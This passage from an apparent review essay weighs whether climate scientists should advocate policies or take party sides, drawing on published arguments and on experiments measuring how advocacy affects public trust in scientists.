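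His practical advice was better than the remark. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, such as Hansen's loaded dice. He also thought scientists should publish at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. Above all, he wanted them to warn audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values. When they gave odds, he wanted them to explain how much of the estimate was based on data and how much on their own judgement.

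Schneider thought that one person could both report the science and recommend a policy, as long as the audience could tell the two apart. Much of the later argument is about whether audiences can make that distinction.

### Tamsin Edwards and the case for declining to answer

Tamsin Edwards, then a climate scientist at the University of Bristol, thought climate scientists should not advocate policies. When someone at a science festival asked her panel about carbon taxes, she refused to answer, although the chair asked repeatedly and joked that she shouldn't be embarrassed by her lack of knowledge. She defended her refusal in a July 2013 Guardian article, reprinted as *Climate Scientists Must Not Act as Policy Advocates*.

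One of Edwards's two arguments was that advocacy by climate scientists had damaged public trust, because many sceptics suspected that environmental activism had influenced how researchers gathered and read the evidence. Sceptics told her that they wanted "more Dr. Edwards and fewer zealous advocates", even though her scientific views were entirely mainstream. A writer for Grist objected that she offered no evidence of the damage, and doubted that scientists' support for particular policies made much difference either way. Her experience is some evidence that avoiding advocacy can win over sceptics who already talk to scientists. It is not much evidence about anyone else, which is why researchers later ran experiments on the question.

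Her other argument was about abuse of authority, and it would hold even if advocacy didn't reduce trust. Few climate scientists are experts on taxes or power stations. Those who study how climate, economy and politics interact still can't say how much economic growth to give up for an ecosystem, or how to weigh people alive now against people in the future. She compared the climate scientist to a flood forecaster, who maps the probability of flooding but doesn't decide what risk is acceptable or how to spend the money for sea defences. In her experience, prefacing an answer with "this is just my personal opinion" didn't help, because people had asked a scientist to get an expert's answer and ignored the preface.

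In a post reprinted on the blog Desdemona Despair, Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, replied that the public can tell science from advocacy. Goldman (2013), writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, answered in *Scientists Have a Responsibility to Engage* that climate scientists have the same right as other citizens to express their views. That is true, but Edwards was asking scientists not to use that right, and people can misuse their authority while staying within their rights.

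The example of the flood forecaster is a better challenge to Edwards's rule. If a river is about to burst its banks, we expect the forecaster to tell people to leave, much as in Pielke's example of an approaching tornado. Edwards's rule suits choices on which people's values differ, such as who should pay for the sea wall, much better than it suits a warning to evacuate. Scientists who think climate change is already an emergency will feel that her rule forbids the warning as well as the budget advice, but Edwards would say that "cut emissions" is already budget advice.

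### Ulf Büntgen and interests in the outcome

The argument started again in 2024, when Ulf Büntgen, a professor of geography at Cambridge, published a short comment in the journal npj Climate Action. He thought scholars should have no prior stake in what their studies find, so he worried about climate scientists becoming activists. He also worried about activists pretending to be scientists. According to the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, he thought some scholars used information selectively or blamed human-caused warming for too much, and that this could reduce the field's credibility. But he had "no problem with scholars taking public positions on climate issues".

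Büntgen objects mainly to bias in research, although people often group him with Edwards. He would object strongly to a scientist who reported only the most alarming results, even if that scientist never mentioned policy. He might not object to one who did unbiased research and then endorsed a carbon tax, which would break Edwards's rule against recommending policy.

Gavin Schmidt, Hansen's successor at NASA, called the demand for disinterest untenable. In *Science is not value free*, Schmidt (2024) asked whether a doctor working on a vaccine should not want it to work, and answered that scientists need to beware of confirmation bias, the habit of noticing whatever supports what one already believes. This is a good answer to Büntgen's sentence, but the vaccine example also supports Büntgen. Medical researchers can want a vaccine to work, but trials guard against the resulting bias by hiding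 from doctors and patients who received the real one. Climate scientists have fewer such precautions, since they can't run a blinded trial on the Earth.

Tim Palmer, a climate modeller, gave an example in a comment below Schmidt's post. He wrote that some modellers tend to hide their models' errors, perhaps because they fear that admitting them would weaken the models' influence on policy. He said this makes it harder to get money to fix the errors, because research funders have heard only how good the models are. Palmer supports cutting emissions, so he had no political reason to invent this. His impression alone doesn't show how common the habit is, but it describes a plausible way for commitment to a good cause to damage research without anyone faking a result.

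### Gavin Schmidt and declared values

Schmidt had argued for open advocacy since at least December 2013, when he gave a lecture in Schneider's memory to the American Geophysical Union. *Gavin Schmidt … Speaking up and Speaking Out* (Lieberman, 2013) describes how he read out statements and asked the audience to raise their hands at any they considered advocacy to avoid. They included "Funding for scientific research should be a higher priority" and "Global warming should be in the high school science curriculum". As fewer hands went up, he pointed out that every statement was about what people *should* do. The scientists in the room were already advocates and objected only to some kinds of advocacy.

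His scheme combines what a scientist knows (what is) with what the scientist values (what matters) to get a recommendation (what we should do). A recommendation always needs both, so a scientist who recommends anything has values at work, and listeners will guess at them if the scientist keeps quiet. Schmidt (2015), in *What should climate scientists advocate for?*, concluded that public statements in a politicised field are inevitably advocacy and that scientists should explain the values behind them. In the lecture he gave rules for doing it responsibly. Scientists should:

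- describe their values truthfully and show how those lead to the policy;
- separate their own conclusions from the scientific consensus;
- admit that people with other values would choose differently;
- watch for the effect of their values on their objectivity.

The argument for scientists declaring their political opinions is mostly about trust. A scientist who hides an opinion behind a claim of neutrality loses trust as soon as somebody discovers it, but critics can't expose an opinion the scientist has already declared.

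The American climatologist Judith Curry, who has long criticised her field for understating uncertainty, thought the hand-raising exercise proved less than it seemed to because Schmidt's examples differed greatly in kind (Curry, 2013). She was right. Wanting the greenhouse effect in a school textbook and wanting a ban on coal are both preferences, but people who disagree about almost everything else can share the first. A definition of advocacy that covers both can't help a scientist decide how far to go.

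Declaring one's values also has a limited effect, because readers learn which way an author might lean but not whether the author did lean, or by how much. It may put people off as well. Palmer finds that undecided listeners take his account of the science more seriously when he keeps his preferences out of it, since otherwise they can think "oh well he would say that".

Schmidt overreached at the end of his 2024 post, where he wrote that people who criticise a scientist for advocating at all, without discussing the values involved, are not arguing in good faith. That is true of some critics, but Edwards accepted the mainstream science, had cared about the environment since her school days, and turned down the chance to promote her own preferences, so it's hard to see what tactical advantage she was after.

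### Neutrality as a myth, and the duty to act

Christel van Eck, Lydia Messling and the atmospheric scientist Katharine Hayhoe replied to Büntgen in the same journal in 2024, calling neutrality a myth. They argued that value-free science is unattainable and undesirable, and that scientists should be open about their values and their reasons for advocacy. Their claim applies to research as well as public conduct, and draws on philosophical objections to the value-free ideal that go back to Richard Rudner.

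Palmer accepted that scientists should be open about their value judgements but rejected the rest. He argued that saying we must cut emissions "to reduce the risk of extreme weather and sea-level rise" is value-free, and that a scientific academy could say it on behalf of all its members. Saying only that we must cut emissions is not value-free, because it assumes that the members want to reduce the risk enough to pay for it. The distinction is sound and useful, but the word "must" in the first statement implies that nothing else would reduce the risk, which someone who favoured reflecting sunlight back into space would dispute. Scientists can therefore narrow the options without noticing, even when they make a recommendation conditional on a goal.

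Anguelovski and colleagues (2025), in *The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of science-based activism*, shifted the debate from whether scientists may engage in activism to whether they should. They argue that scientists have both a right and a responsibility to do so, because their expertise and ethical responsibility position them well to change policy. They also fairly criticize Büntgen for defining neither "science" nor "activism". They use "activism" for activities ranging from turning research into something society can use to taking part in policy or civic events. On that definition, a hydrologist who writes a plain summary for the city council is an activist. Few people would deny that she should write it, but a duty to march or block a road would need further argument.

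One objection to the idea that expertise obliges scientists to campaign for particular policies is that knowing about a danger creates only a duty to warn people of it. A duty to campaign based on expertise would also bind experts on every side, so a climate scientist who sincerely believes that emissions limits will do more harm than good would be obliged to campaign against them.

Fossen, in *Academic Activism and the Climate Crisis*, avoids part of this problem by basing the responsibility on membership of the academic community. In this view, academics should listen to their colleagues' warnings and act on them, whatever their subject. A historian could then protest without claiming expertise in climate science, but the public would have less reason to give that protest special weight.

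Malik, Ford and Hamidi (2026), in *A critique of climate objectivity in the context of global injustice*, make the broadest version of the moral claim and call silence "a form of complicity". Their most concrete example is economic modelling. Cost-benefit models build in a commitment to continued growth and a discount rate, which counts future harms for less than present ones, though people often treat these models as neutral. Someone does not avoid politics by declining to question these assumptions. This is a strong argument for disclosing them, but an economist can do that by publishing results for several discount rates, without joining a campaign.

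### What 47 climate scientists told an interviewer

Most of these authors wrote to persuade others of a view they already held. Messling and colleagues studied why climate scientists disagree. Between April and August 2018 they interviewed 47 people, 27 based in the United States and 20 in Britain, for an average of 70 minutes each. Forty-one were natural scientists who did climate research, and the other six helped such scientists communicate. The researchers coded the transcripts line by line and sorted the arguments into four groups.

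| | Integrity of science | Role of scientists in society |
|---|---|---|
| **Advocacy is a threat** | Biased science | Abuse of authority |
| **Advocacy is needed** | Defence of science | Duty as experts and citizens |

Büntgen's comment belongs mainly in the top left cell, Edwards's argument about expertise in the top right, and Anguelovski's in the bottom right. One scientist could accept the arguments in all four cells. Correcting a politician's false claim, for example, may defend science and also draw accusations of bias.

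Scientists who feared a reputation for bias often worried more about what colleagues would think than about what the public would. One interviewee said the real danger was losing colleagues' support. Many younger scientists wanted to speak out more but worried about their careers, and some planned to wait until they were known for sound research. Edwards's point about disclaimers also came up in a story about a scientist who spoke as a citizen but was heard as an expert and got into trouble for it.

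Defending science often meant correcting false statements, and in 2018 the American interviewees had a president who had called climate change a hoax. One said that his job was "not to promote climate action" but to defend science. The study also describes how a scientist can slide from defending science into promoting action. A researcher might brief officials carefully and recommend nothing. When the policy doesn't change, she assumes they haven't understood and briefs them again, and she grows frustrated when it still stays the same. But the officials may have understood her and weighed the costs differently. Her belief that the facts make the answer obvious is a political judgement, though she may sincerely think she has only been explaining the facts.

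The study doesn't show how many climate scientists hold each view, because the researchers wanted to map the arguments and recruited people they knew to be relevant, then found others through them. The interviews took place before the large wave of climate protests that began later in 2018. Messling and van Eck had meanwhile taken a side in the debate by co-writing the reply to Büntgen, although the interview paper makes no recommendation about which kinds of advocacy are acceptable.

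### The Energy Department's report of 2025

People soon used all four arguments in a single dispute in the United States. On 29 July 2025 the Department of Energy released a review of climate science by five authors whom the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen. They were Curry, the climatologists John Christy and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin, and Ross McKitrick, the economist who had criticised the hockey stick. They agreed that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that many models exaggerate the warming, that US records show no long-term increase in most kinds of extreme weather, and that warming might do less economic damage than is commonly believed.

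On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, citing the five authors' work in support. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks.

More than 85 scientists published a rebuttal of over 400 pages in early September. Dessler organised it with Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. The scientists accused the five of misrepresenting research and choosing convenient data, and judged the report unfit to inform policy. Zeke Hausfather, who led the 2019 study that found that past climate models had performed well, said the five had left out its main conclusion and used one figure from its supplementary material to cast doubt on models. Ben Santer also said they had misrepresented his work.

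Curry (2012), in *Refocusing the debate about advocacy*, endorsed a definition under which scientists may evaluate policies without becoming advocates, as long as they don't prescribe one. If the goal is to protect an ecosystem, for example, they can say that policy X will fail and policy Z will probably succeed. Curry (2015), in *Science, uncertainty and advocacy*, applied this to herself. She had called proposed limits on carbon ineffective, but she didn't consider herself an advocate because she was not promoting any particular policy.

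Much of the Energy Department report passes Edwards's test. For example, the five wrote that American policies would have undetectably small direct effects on the global climate, which is an evaluation. But a scientist could write much the same about almost any single country, so the sentence can be accurate and still steer readers towards doing nothing. The five also warned that "excessively aggressive" limits on emissions could do more harm than good. Excessive limits do more harm than good by definition, and deciding which limits are excessive requires the value judgements that Edwards wanted scientists to avoid. With this warning the five came close to advocacy, which includes advising against a policy.

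The 85 scientists who wrote the rebuttal were mainly correcting the record. They argued about data and citations and proposed no emissions target. But they also had a policy decision in view, since they submitted the document during the public comment period, and defending the science behind the 2009 finding helped to defend the finding itself. Both groups could say that they were protecting science, the 85 from misrepresentation and the five from overconfidence. All of them were advocates under Schmidt's broad definition, which doesn't settle who was right.

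Büntgen's worry about selective evidence matters more here than the labels, because outsiders can check it. Anyone can read Hausfather's paper and see whether the five described it fairly, without knowing how any of the authors vote. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in a separate assessment in September that the evidence of harm from human-caused greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

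The five had written their draft in about two months, without the open review that IPCC reports go through. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Environmental Defense Fund sued over how the department had set up the group, and the department dissolved the group in September. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and open meetings.

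The EPA repealed the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, and health and environmental groups sued within days. By then the agency had stopped relying on the five authors' report. It argued instead that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change, and that even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have no material effect on the global climate by 2100. Climate models can estimate the size of that effect, but whether it is "material" depends on how much a small reduction in warming is worth.

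## Experiments on scientists who recommend policies or take party sides

Neither Tamsin Edwards nor Gavin Schmidt had much evidence about how the public reacts when climate scientists recommend policies. In 2014 John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University tested this experimentally. They invented a climate scientist, varied how far he went in recommending a policy, and asked Americans what they thought of him.

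This is a vignette experiment, in which each person reads a randomly assigned description of a scientist. The groups should therefore be alike, on average, in politics, education and everything else, so a difference in their ratings too large to be due to chance must come from the description. The surveys taken after the 2009 emails could not separate causes in this way.

### Dave Wilson's six posts

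The invented scientist was Dr Dave Wilson. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, a magazine article on the study, reports that 1,235 Americans read a short biography that presented Wilson either as a climate scientist or as the chief meteorologist of a local television station. Each person then read one of six Facebook posts, in which Wilson:

- reported that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million;
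- added information about the risks and effects of climate change;
- discussed the pros and cons of two policies;
- urged people to act, without saying how;
- called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants;
- called for more nuclear power plants.

People then rated Wilson's credibility, judged whether science or personal politics had motivated him, and said how much they trusted climate scientists in general. His credibility fell only when he called for nuclear power, and Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, described the drop as slight. Trust in climate scientists as a group hardly changed.

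Climate Access' *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, a summary of the study, mentions that readers saw more political influence and more intent to persuade in some of the stronger posts. But a member of Kotcher's team wrote in The Conversation that readers rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Even the strongest post was therefore fairly mild, and none of the six mentioned a party.

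Jacobs's conclusion that scientists should avoid getting too specific doesn't follow, because the call to limit power-plant emissions was about as specific as the call for nuclear plants and did no measurable harm. The unpopularity of nuclear power is a better explanation, since just over half of Americans polled in 2014 opposed building new plants. Kotcher and his colleagues also suggested that readers might have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear energy.

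Simon Donner, who had proposed the continuum from science to advocacy, wrote a commentary on the study. He welcomed the findings but warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences, according to the publisher's announcement, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

### What the null results can hide

The study was too small to rule out modest losses of credibility. About 205 people read each post. To compare two groups of that size, we need to know how large a true difference must be before the study is likely to notice it. Researchers usually ask for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With *n* people in each group, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly:

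*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

Here *d* is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and √(2/*n*) is the typical error from the luck of who ends up in which group. A result must be 1.96 of these errors away from zero to count as significant. Another 0.84 is needed to give the study an 80% chance of getting past that line, which makes 2.8 in all. For Kotcher's study:

2.8 × √(2/205) ≈ 0.28

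A difference of 0.28 is fairly small. If we picked one reader of each post at random, the reader of the neutral post would give Wilson the higher rating about 58% of the time, instead of 50%. But many people would care about losses smaller than that, and the study would often have missed them:

| True loss of credibility (standard deviations) | Chance that the study detects it |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17% |
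| 0.15 | 33% |
| 0.20 | 53% |
| 0.28 | about 80% |

Thürmer and colleagues later studied conventional activism and found a loss of about 0.15. Kotcher's team would have had only a one-in-three chance of detecting a loss that size. For an 80% chance, they would have needed about 700 readers per post, or more than 4,000 in all.

These calculations also combine people who read about a climate scientist with people who read about a weather presenter. If the two groups were the same size, only about 103 people read each post as a climate scientist's, and the threshold for that group alone rises to about 0.39.

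The null results are still good evidence that one mild recommendation doesn't ruin a scientist's reputation, but they are also compatible with a small loss. If two of the posts had received equal average ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from a loss of about 0.19 to a gain of about 0.19. Jacobs quotes the researchers' cautious conclusion that scientists who call broadly for action "may not harm their credibility at all".

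The nuclear result could also be due to chance. If the researchers compared each of the other five posts with the bare facts without adjusting for the number of comparisons, the probability of at least one false positive would be as high as 23%. The unpopularity of nuclear power makes chance a less likely explanation, and a second experiment by much the same team also suggested that the choice of policy matters.

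### Popular and unpopular policies

*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) also featured Dr Wilson, but added three subjects besides climate change. In late 2015, the researchers showed 2,453 Americans an excerpt from a newspaper article about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. For each subject, Wilson only described the dangers in one version, and in the other two he also proposed a law, either a mild one or a more controversial one. With about 204 readers per version, the study had about as much statistical power as Kotcher's.

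The effects below are changes in credibility, in points on an eight-point scale, compared with the version that only described the dangers. Bold figures are statistically significant. All the figures come from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which the team published after finding errors in its data. Two of the smaller effects changed sign in the correction, but every significant result remained significant.

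| Topic | Mild proposal | Effect | More controversial proposal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Compulsory yearly flu shots | **−0.38** |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medicinal use | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | **+0.28** | Limits on coastal building | **+0.26** |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | **+0.30** | A regulatory measure | −0.01 |

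The standard deviation of the ratings was 1.42 points, so proposing compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's average rating by about 0.27 standard deviations, while proposing solar rebates raised it by about 0.21 compared with recommending nothing. Perhaps the solar proposal helped because people who have just heard about a danger like to hear what can be done about it.

Limits on coastal building were also controversial, yet recommending them raised Wilson's credibility, so controversy alone doesn't explain the pattern. Beall and colleagues suggest the results differed because a vaccine mandate would affect everybody, while most people don't own land by the sea. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the proposals differed in many other ways.

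The researchers also asked why people thought Wilson had written the article. On all four topics, readers thought he was keener to persuade the public when he proposed a law. People who thought he wanted to persuade gave him slightly higher ratings on flu and climate change, and no lower ratings on the other topics. People who thought he wanted to promote himself rated him lower. These are only correlations, since the researchers didn't assign the motives at random, and people who already liked Wilson may have assumed his motives were good.

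In *The Communication of Value Judgements* (2022), Viktoria Cologna and colleagues tested a distinction similar to that between evaluating a policy and prescribing it. They showed 367 people in German-speaking Switzerland a tweet by an invented Professor Keller. Half read that higher carbon taxes were one effective way to limit climate change. The rest read that the internationally agreed climate goals were not enough and that Keller urged the government to raise the taxes. On a six-point scale, Keller's average trustworthiness rating was 4.35 in the first version and 4.22 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but people found him slightly less objective when he challenged the agreed goals.

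A second study of 819 people, who each saw both kinds of tweet, again found no overall difference. In both studies, trust depended strongly on whether people already supported the policy. The tax itself seems to have mattered more to the Swiss public than the distinction Edwards might draw between describing what a tax would do and demanding one.

There are three reasons for caution. Every version included a favourable statement about a policy, so the studies can't show whether saying nothing is safer. Support for the policy predated the experiment, and some people may have supported carbon taxes because they trusted climate scientists. Finally, the researchers excluded anyone whose average trust rating was at least two standard deviations from the mean (64 of 883 people in the second study), which could have removed some of the people who reacted most strongly.

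### Options and imperatives

How a scientist recommends a policy may matter as well as which policy they recommend. Roger Pielke Jr objects to scientists who claim that "the science" requires a particular decision. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) tested whether the German public objects too. They use "epistocrat" to mean an expert who treats a research finding as proof of what the government must do.

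The experiments covered three disputes, with nearly 2,000 people in each: whether to close schools during the COVID-19 pandemic, whether to ban domestic flights because of climate change, and whether to shoot wolves near homes or protect them. People read a news item about a scientist who took one side. In one version, he said that his findings left no doubt and that politicians "must now listen to the science". In the other, he reported the same findings and favoured the same policy, but acknowledged other considerations and called for an open debate.

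The open style raised trust in the scientist by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in the disputes over flights and wolves, whichever side he took. That is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, about the smallest effect Kotcher's study could detect. In the dispute over schools, the gain was only 0.15 points when the scientist favoured closing them and close to zero when he favoured keeping them open. The benefit was generally largest among people who disagreed with his advice. Advocates most need to reach these people, so the style is worth adopting even if the average gain is small.

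People's prior opinions still mattered more than the scientist's style. When he proposed banning domestic flights, trust in him was 0.39 points higher for each extra point of support for restricting air traffic, again on a seven-point scale. Trust would therefore differ by about 1.5 points between someone who answered 2 and someone who answered 6, four times the effect of changing his style.

Post and Bienzeisler call the open style "honest brokering", but Pielke would probably call their scientist a courteous issue advocate, because the scientist argues for one policy while conceding that others may disagree. An honest broker would set out the range of choices. The experiment also had no version in which the scientist gave no advice, so it shows that people trust him more when he makes a modest recommendation than when he claims scientific proof, but not whether a modest recommendation lowers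 trust at all.

Trust may also depend on whether a message matches what the audience expects. Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, who told some people that climate scientists mostly aim to inform and others that they mostly aim to persuade. A persuasive message raised trust among people who expected persuasion and lowered it among those who expected information. This supports Schmidt's advice to be open about one's aims. However, declaring values can also reduce trust. Cologna and colleagues describe another experiment in which a public-health scientist declared a preference for economic growth or for protecting health, and trust seemed to depend on whether the reader shared that preference.

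In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), 996 Dutch people read about replacing garden tiles with plants. An advocating professor told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers rated him slightly more credible than a neutral professor, by less than 0.2 standard deviations, mainly because they found him more sensitive and caring. The experiment can't separate the effect of the advocacy from that of the personal detail. Gardens are also a relatively uncontroversial subject, and even here the advocate did relatively worse among people who were less worried about climate change. His readers also felt no more called to change their gardens than the neutral professor's readers did.

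van Eck and van der Meer (2025), in *Narratives of hope and concern?*, had a Professor Wilson write blog posts for 882 Americans. In some he was hopeful or frightened about the planet's future, and in others he kept his feelings to himself. Some posts also included a story about his children's school closing in a heat wave. Neither the emotion nor the story significantly lowered his credibility. Both experiments suggest that a scientist can sound like a person with feelings about the subject without losing much trust, though neither tested a divisive policy.

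### What people say they want

In surveys reported in a 2021 paper by Cologna and colleagues, majorities of the German public, the American public and climate scientists supported policy advocacy by climate researchers. According to van Sebille and colleagues, 74% of the American public and 70% of the German public wanted climate scientists to advocate specific policies. People thought that a scientist who advocated policies would be less objective but no less honest or trustworthy, and more likely to act in society's interest. Someone who values scientists mainly for their impartiality would still see the lower perceived objectivity as a loss.

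Responses to other questions are less favorable. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which only 51% of Americans (67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans) thought scientists should take an active role in policy debates. In Danish focus groups, citizens, journalists and scientists largely preferred neutral communication to policy prescriptions. Some of this variation must come from the wording, since "scientists" may bring to mind different people from "climate scientists", and an "active role" could mean anything from answering questions to running a campaign.

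The largest survey, published in 2025 by Cologna and a large international team, covers 68 countries. Thürmer and colleagues report that it found 54% of people worldwide supported scientists' advocacy and 20% opposed it, which leaves about a quarter with no clear view. A scientist who speaks to a general audience can therefore expect some listeners to disapprove.

The same survey also measured trust in scientists with 12 questions on competence, integrity, benevolence and openness, and ranked the countries by their scores. Yang and Ma (2026) challenged the ranking in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*. Comparing average scores assumes that people who trust scientists equally will give similar answers wherever they live. But if people in one country habitually avoid the extremes of a scale, their average may differ from another country's even though their trust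 is the same. Yang and Ma tested the assumption on 69,534 responses and found that it did not hold.

They then used a statistical method that tries to correct for such differences. The method worked acceptably only for the questions on benevolence and openness, so they dropped those on competence and integrity. In the new ranking, 62 of the 68 countries changed position, typically by about three places and in one case by 15.

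This is less damaging to the survey than it sounds, because most of the reshuffling came from measuring a narrower kind of trust. Dropping half the questions moved 62 countries even before the correction, which then moved only 36, typically by one place. The overall order stayed very similar. The difference between 20th and 23rd place may mean little, but the broad contrast between the top and bottom of the list probably holds. Yang and Ma did not re-examine the separate question behind the 54% figure, but answering habits could affect that too.

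### Taking a party's side

The studies so far mostly concern scientists who backed a policy. On 22 April 2017, three months after Donald Trump took office, scientists and their supporters held the March for Science in Washington and many other cities. The organisers called it non-partisan. Before the march, one geologist warned that it would "trivialize and politicize" science. Kotcher's colleague warned in The Conversation that conservatives might dismiss the marchers if they saw it as a protest against Trump.

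The political scientist Matthew Motta surveyed Americans just before and just after the march. Thürmer and colleagues summarise the result as polarisation, with liberals' opinion of scientists improving and conservatives' worsening. Because the surveys were so close together, slow changes in opinion are unlikely to explain the result. But the whole country was exposed to the march at once, so there was no comparison group, and the surveys can't separate the marchers' effect from that of the news coverage.

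The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, which allowed a clearer test of the effect of taking a party's side. In a 2023 study, Floyd Zhang showed some people the endorsement and others an article about Nature's plans for a new design. Post and Bienzeisler report that Trump supporters who read the endorsement considered Nature more biased and less well informed about science than those who read about the design. Because the articles were assigned at random, Zhang could attribute the difference to the endorsement. However, people may expect more neutrality from a journal than from a scientist who publishes in it.

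In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) examined Twitter posts by 97,737 American academics between 2016 and 2022. They found that 44% had expressed a political opinion on at least one of five subjects, including abortion, immigration and climate action, compared with 7% of other American users. The researchers then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented profiles of academics with political posts based on real tweets. They repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people and got the same main results.

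| The academic's posts | Credibility, compared with a neutral academic | Willingness to read the academic's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −11% |

On average, people found neutral academics the most credible, and academics lost more credibility the more strongly their posts favored either party. The results differed by the party of the audience. Democrats found Democratic and neutral academics about equally credible and Republican ones less credible. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican academics. They found strongly Republican academics less credible, and Democratic academics less credible still.

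The much larger penalty for strong Republicans is hard to interpret. The public may judge conservative academics more harshly, which would be unfair to those who argue against climate policy. Or the strongly Republican tweets may have been more extreme than the strongly Democratic ones, since no scale guarantees that real tweets from opposite parties are equally provocative.

Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 135 journalists, who may decide which scientists the public hears from. The journalists rated Republican academics 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion articles in a newsletter. The reductions for Democrats were 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. Liberal journalists outnumbered conservative ones in the sample, and each group was biased against academics from the other side.

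Scientists seem to know about the penalty and even overestimate it. The researchers surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger loss than the experiment found and considered it more acceptable for scientists to express opinions within their own field than outside it.

Staying within their field doesn't always protect scientists' credibility. In a further experiment, Alabrese and colleagues varied whether an economist shared research on a politically charged subject and whether the economist also signalled a party affiliation. Even without a party signal, Democrats found economists more credible when the research suited their politics, and Republicans found them less credible when it did not suit theirs. Signalling a party strengthened or weakened the effect. A climate scientist who reports only findings may face the same problem, because many people already associate the subject with one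 party.

### Why a party may cost more than a policy

Simple arithmetic gives one reason why naming a party could do more damage than naming a policy. Suppose that a share *s* of the audience agrees with a scientist's position and raises its rating by *g*, while everyone else lowers its rating by *l*. The average change is:

*s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *l*

The scientist gains on average only if *s* is larger than *l* / (*g* + *l*). If supporters add 0.2 standard deviations and opponents subtract 0.3, to use invented figures, the scientist needs the support of more than 60% of the audience to gain. A proposal for solar rebates that 75% of people like would bring an average gain of 0.075 standard deviations. An endorsement of a party that half of them like would bring an average loss of 0.05, even though each supporter and opponent reacts just as strongly in both cases. If people give no extra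 credit to their own side, as Democrats seemed to do in the experiment by Alabrese and colleagues, *g* is zero and any opposition brings an average loss.

An audience also learns more about a scientist from their party than from a policy they support. Someone who hears a climate scientist call for limits on power plants can assume the idea came from the research. But a party also has positions on abortion, immigration and income tax, and climate research has no bearing on most of them. Once the audience knows the scientist's party, it can explain the warning as something people on that side usually say. This gives opponents a reason to discount the scientist's findings as well as the advice.

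Recommending a policy can cause a milder version of the same problem. Post and Bienzeisler cite research by Campbell and Kay, who found that Republicans were more sceptical about climate change when they read about it alongside government regulation, and less so when the solution relied on free markets. People sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. A scientist can reduce this risk by mentioning several solutions, but a party endorsement presents only one side.

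Naming a party is probably riskier for a scientist's credibility than recommending a popular policy, but the evidence is still indirect, and how much riskier is unknown. None of these experiments had the same scientist recommend a policy to one group and a party to another. Kotcher's team measured credibility on a rating scale, while Alabrese and colleagues reported percentage changes for academics in many fields, so their results aren't directly comparable. The categories also overlap, since a fierce tweet about climate action expresses a view on policy and probably reveals the scientist's party. Van Eck and van der Meer mention earlier research in which personal or political disclosures on social media had little effect on credibility.

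### From one post to a career

In most of these experiments, people read a few sentences about a stranger and rated that person minutes later. Real audiences often know more about a scientist. They may have heard of James Hansen's forecasts or his arrests, and they will certainly hear from his opponents, whereas participants saw no reply to Wilson's newspaper article. Wilson was also an older white man, which matches the popular image of a scientist, and Kotcher's colleague acknowledged that a woman or a scientist from a minority might have less freedom to advocate.

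Rating a scientist also doesn't commit people to acting on the rating. A person can call a scientist slightly less credible and still evacuate when that scientist forecasts a flood, or can rate the scientist highly and ignore the advice. Alabrese and colleagues measured one kind of behaviour by offering people a newsletter, a much smaller commitment than accepting a carbon tax, and found that they mostly signed up when its politics suited them.

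Most participants in the experiments were American, and the rest came from Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands, all rich democracies. American politics is unusually divided over climate change, so the party effects may be smaller elsewhere. They could be larger in countries where criticising the government is dangerous, but there are no comparable experiments from those countries.

The biggest gap in this research is that no experiment has measured the effect of hearing climate scientists' recommendations repeatedly, though they have been making them for decades. None of the studies described here could detect a loss of trust of 0.05 standard deviations from a single post. If such losses never faded, twenty of them would add up to a full standard deviation, an enormous drop, but they would hardly matter if each faded within a week. American polls show no lasting fall in trust, but they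 can't show what trust would have been if scientists had kept quiet.

Past advocacy may also have affected the comparison groups. In Kotcher's study, conservatives rated Wilson lower than others did even when he only reported the carbon dioxide level. Some of them may have lost trust in climate scientists years earlier because of advocacy, or because of what politicians and broadcasters told them about that advocacy. The experiment could measure only how one more post changed the reputation climate scientists already had in 2014.

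## Climate scientists who protest and break the law

None of the fictional scientists in those experiments did anything illegal. In reality, police have arrested James Hansen several times at protests, and since 2022 many other researchers have blocked roads, chained themselves to doors and gone to court for it. Two research teams have tested how Americans view scientists who do this, and their results seem to conflict.

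### Arrests and dismissals

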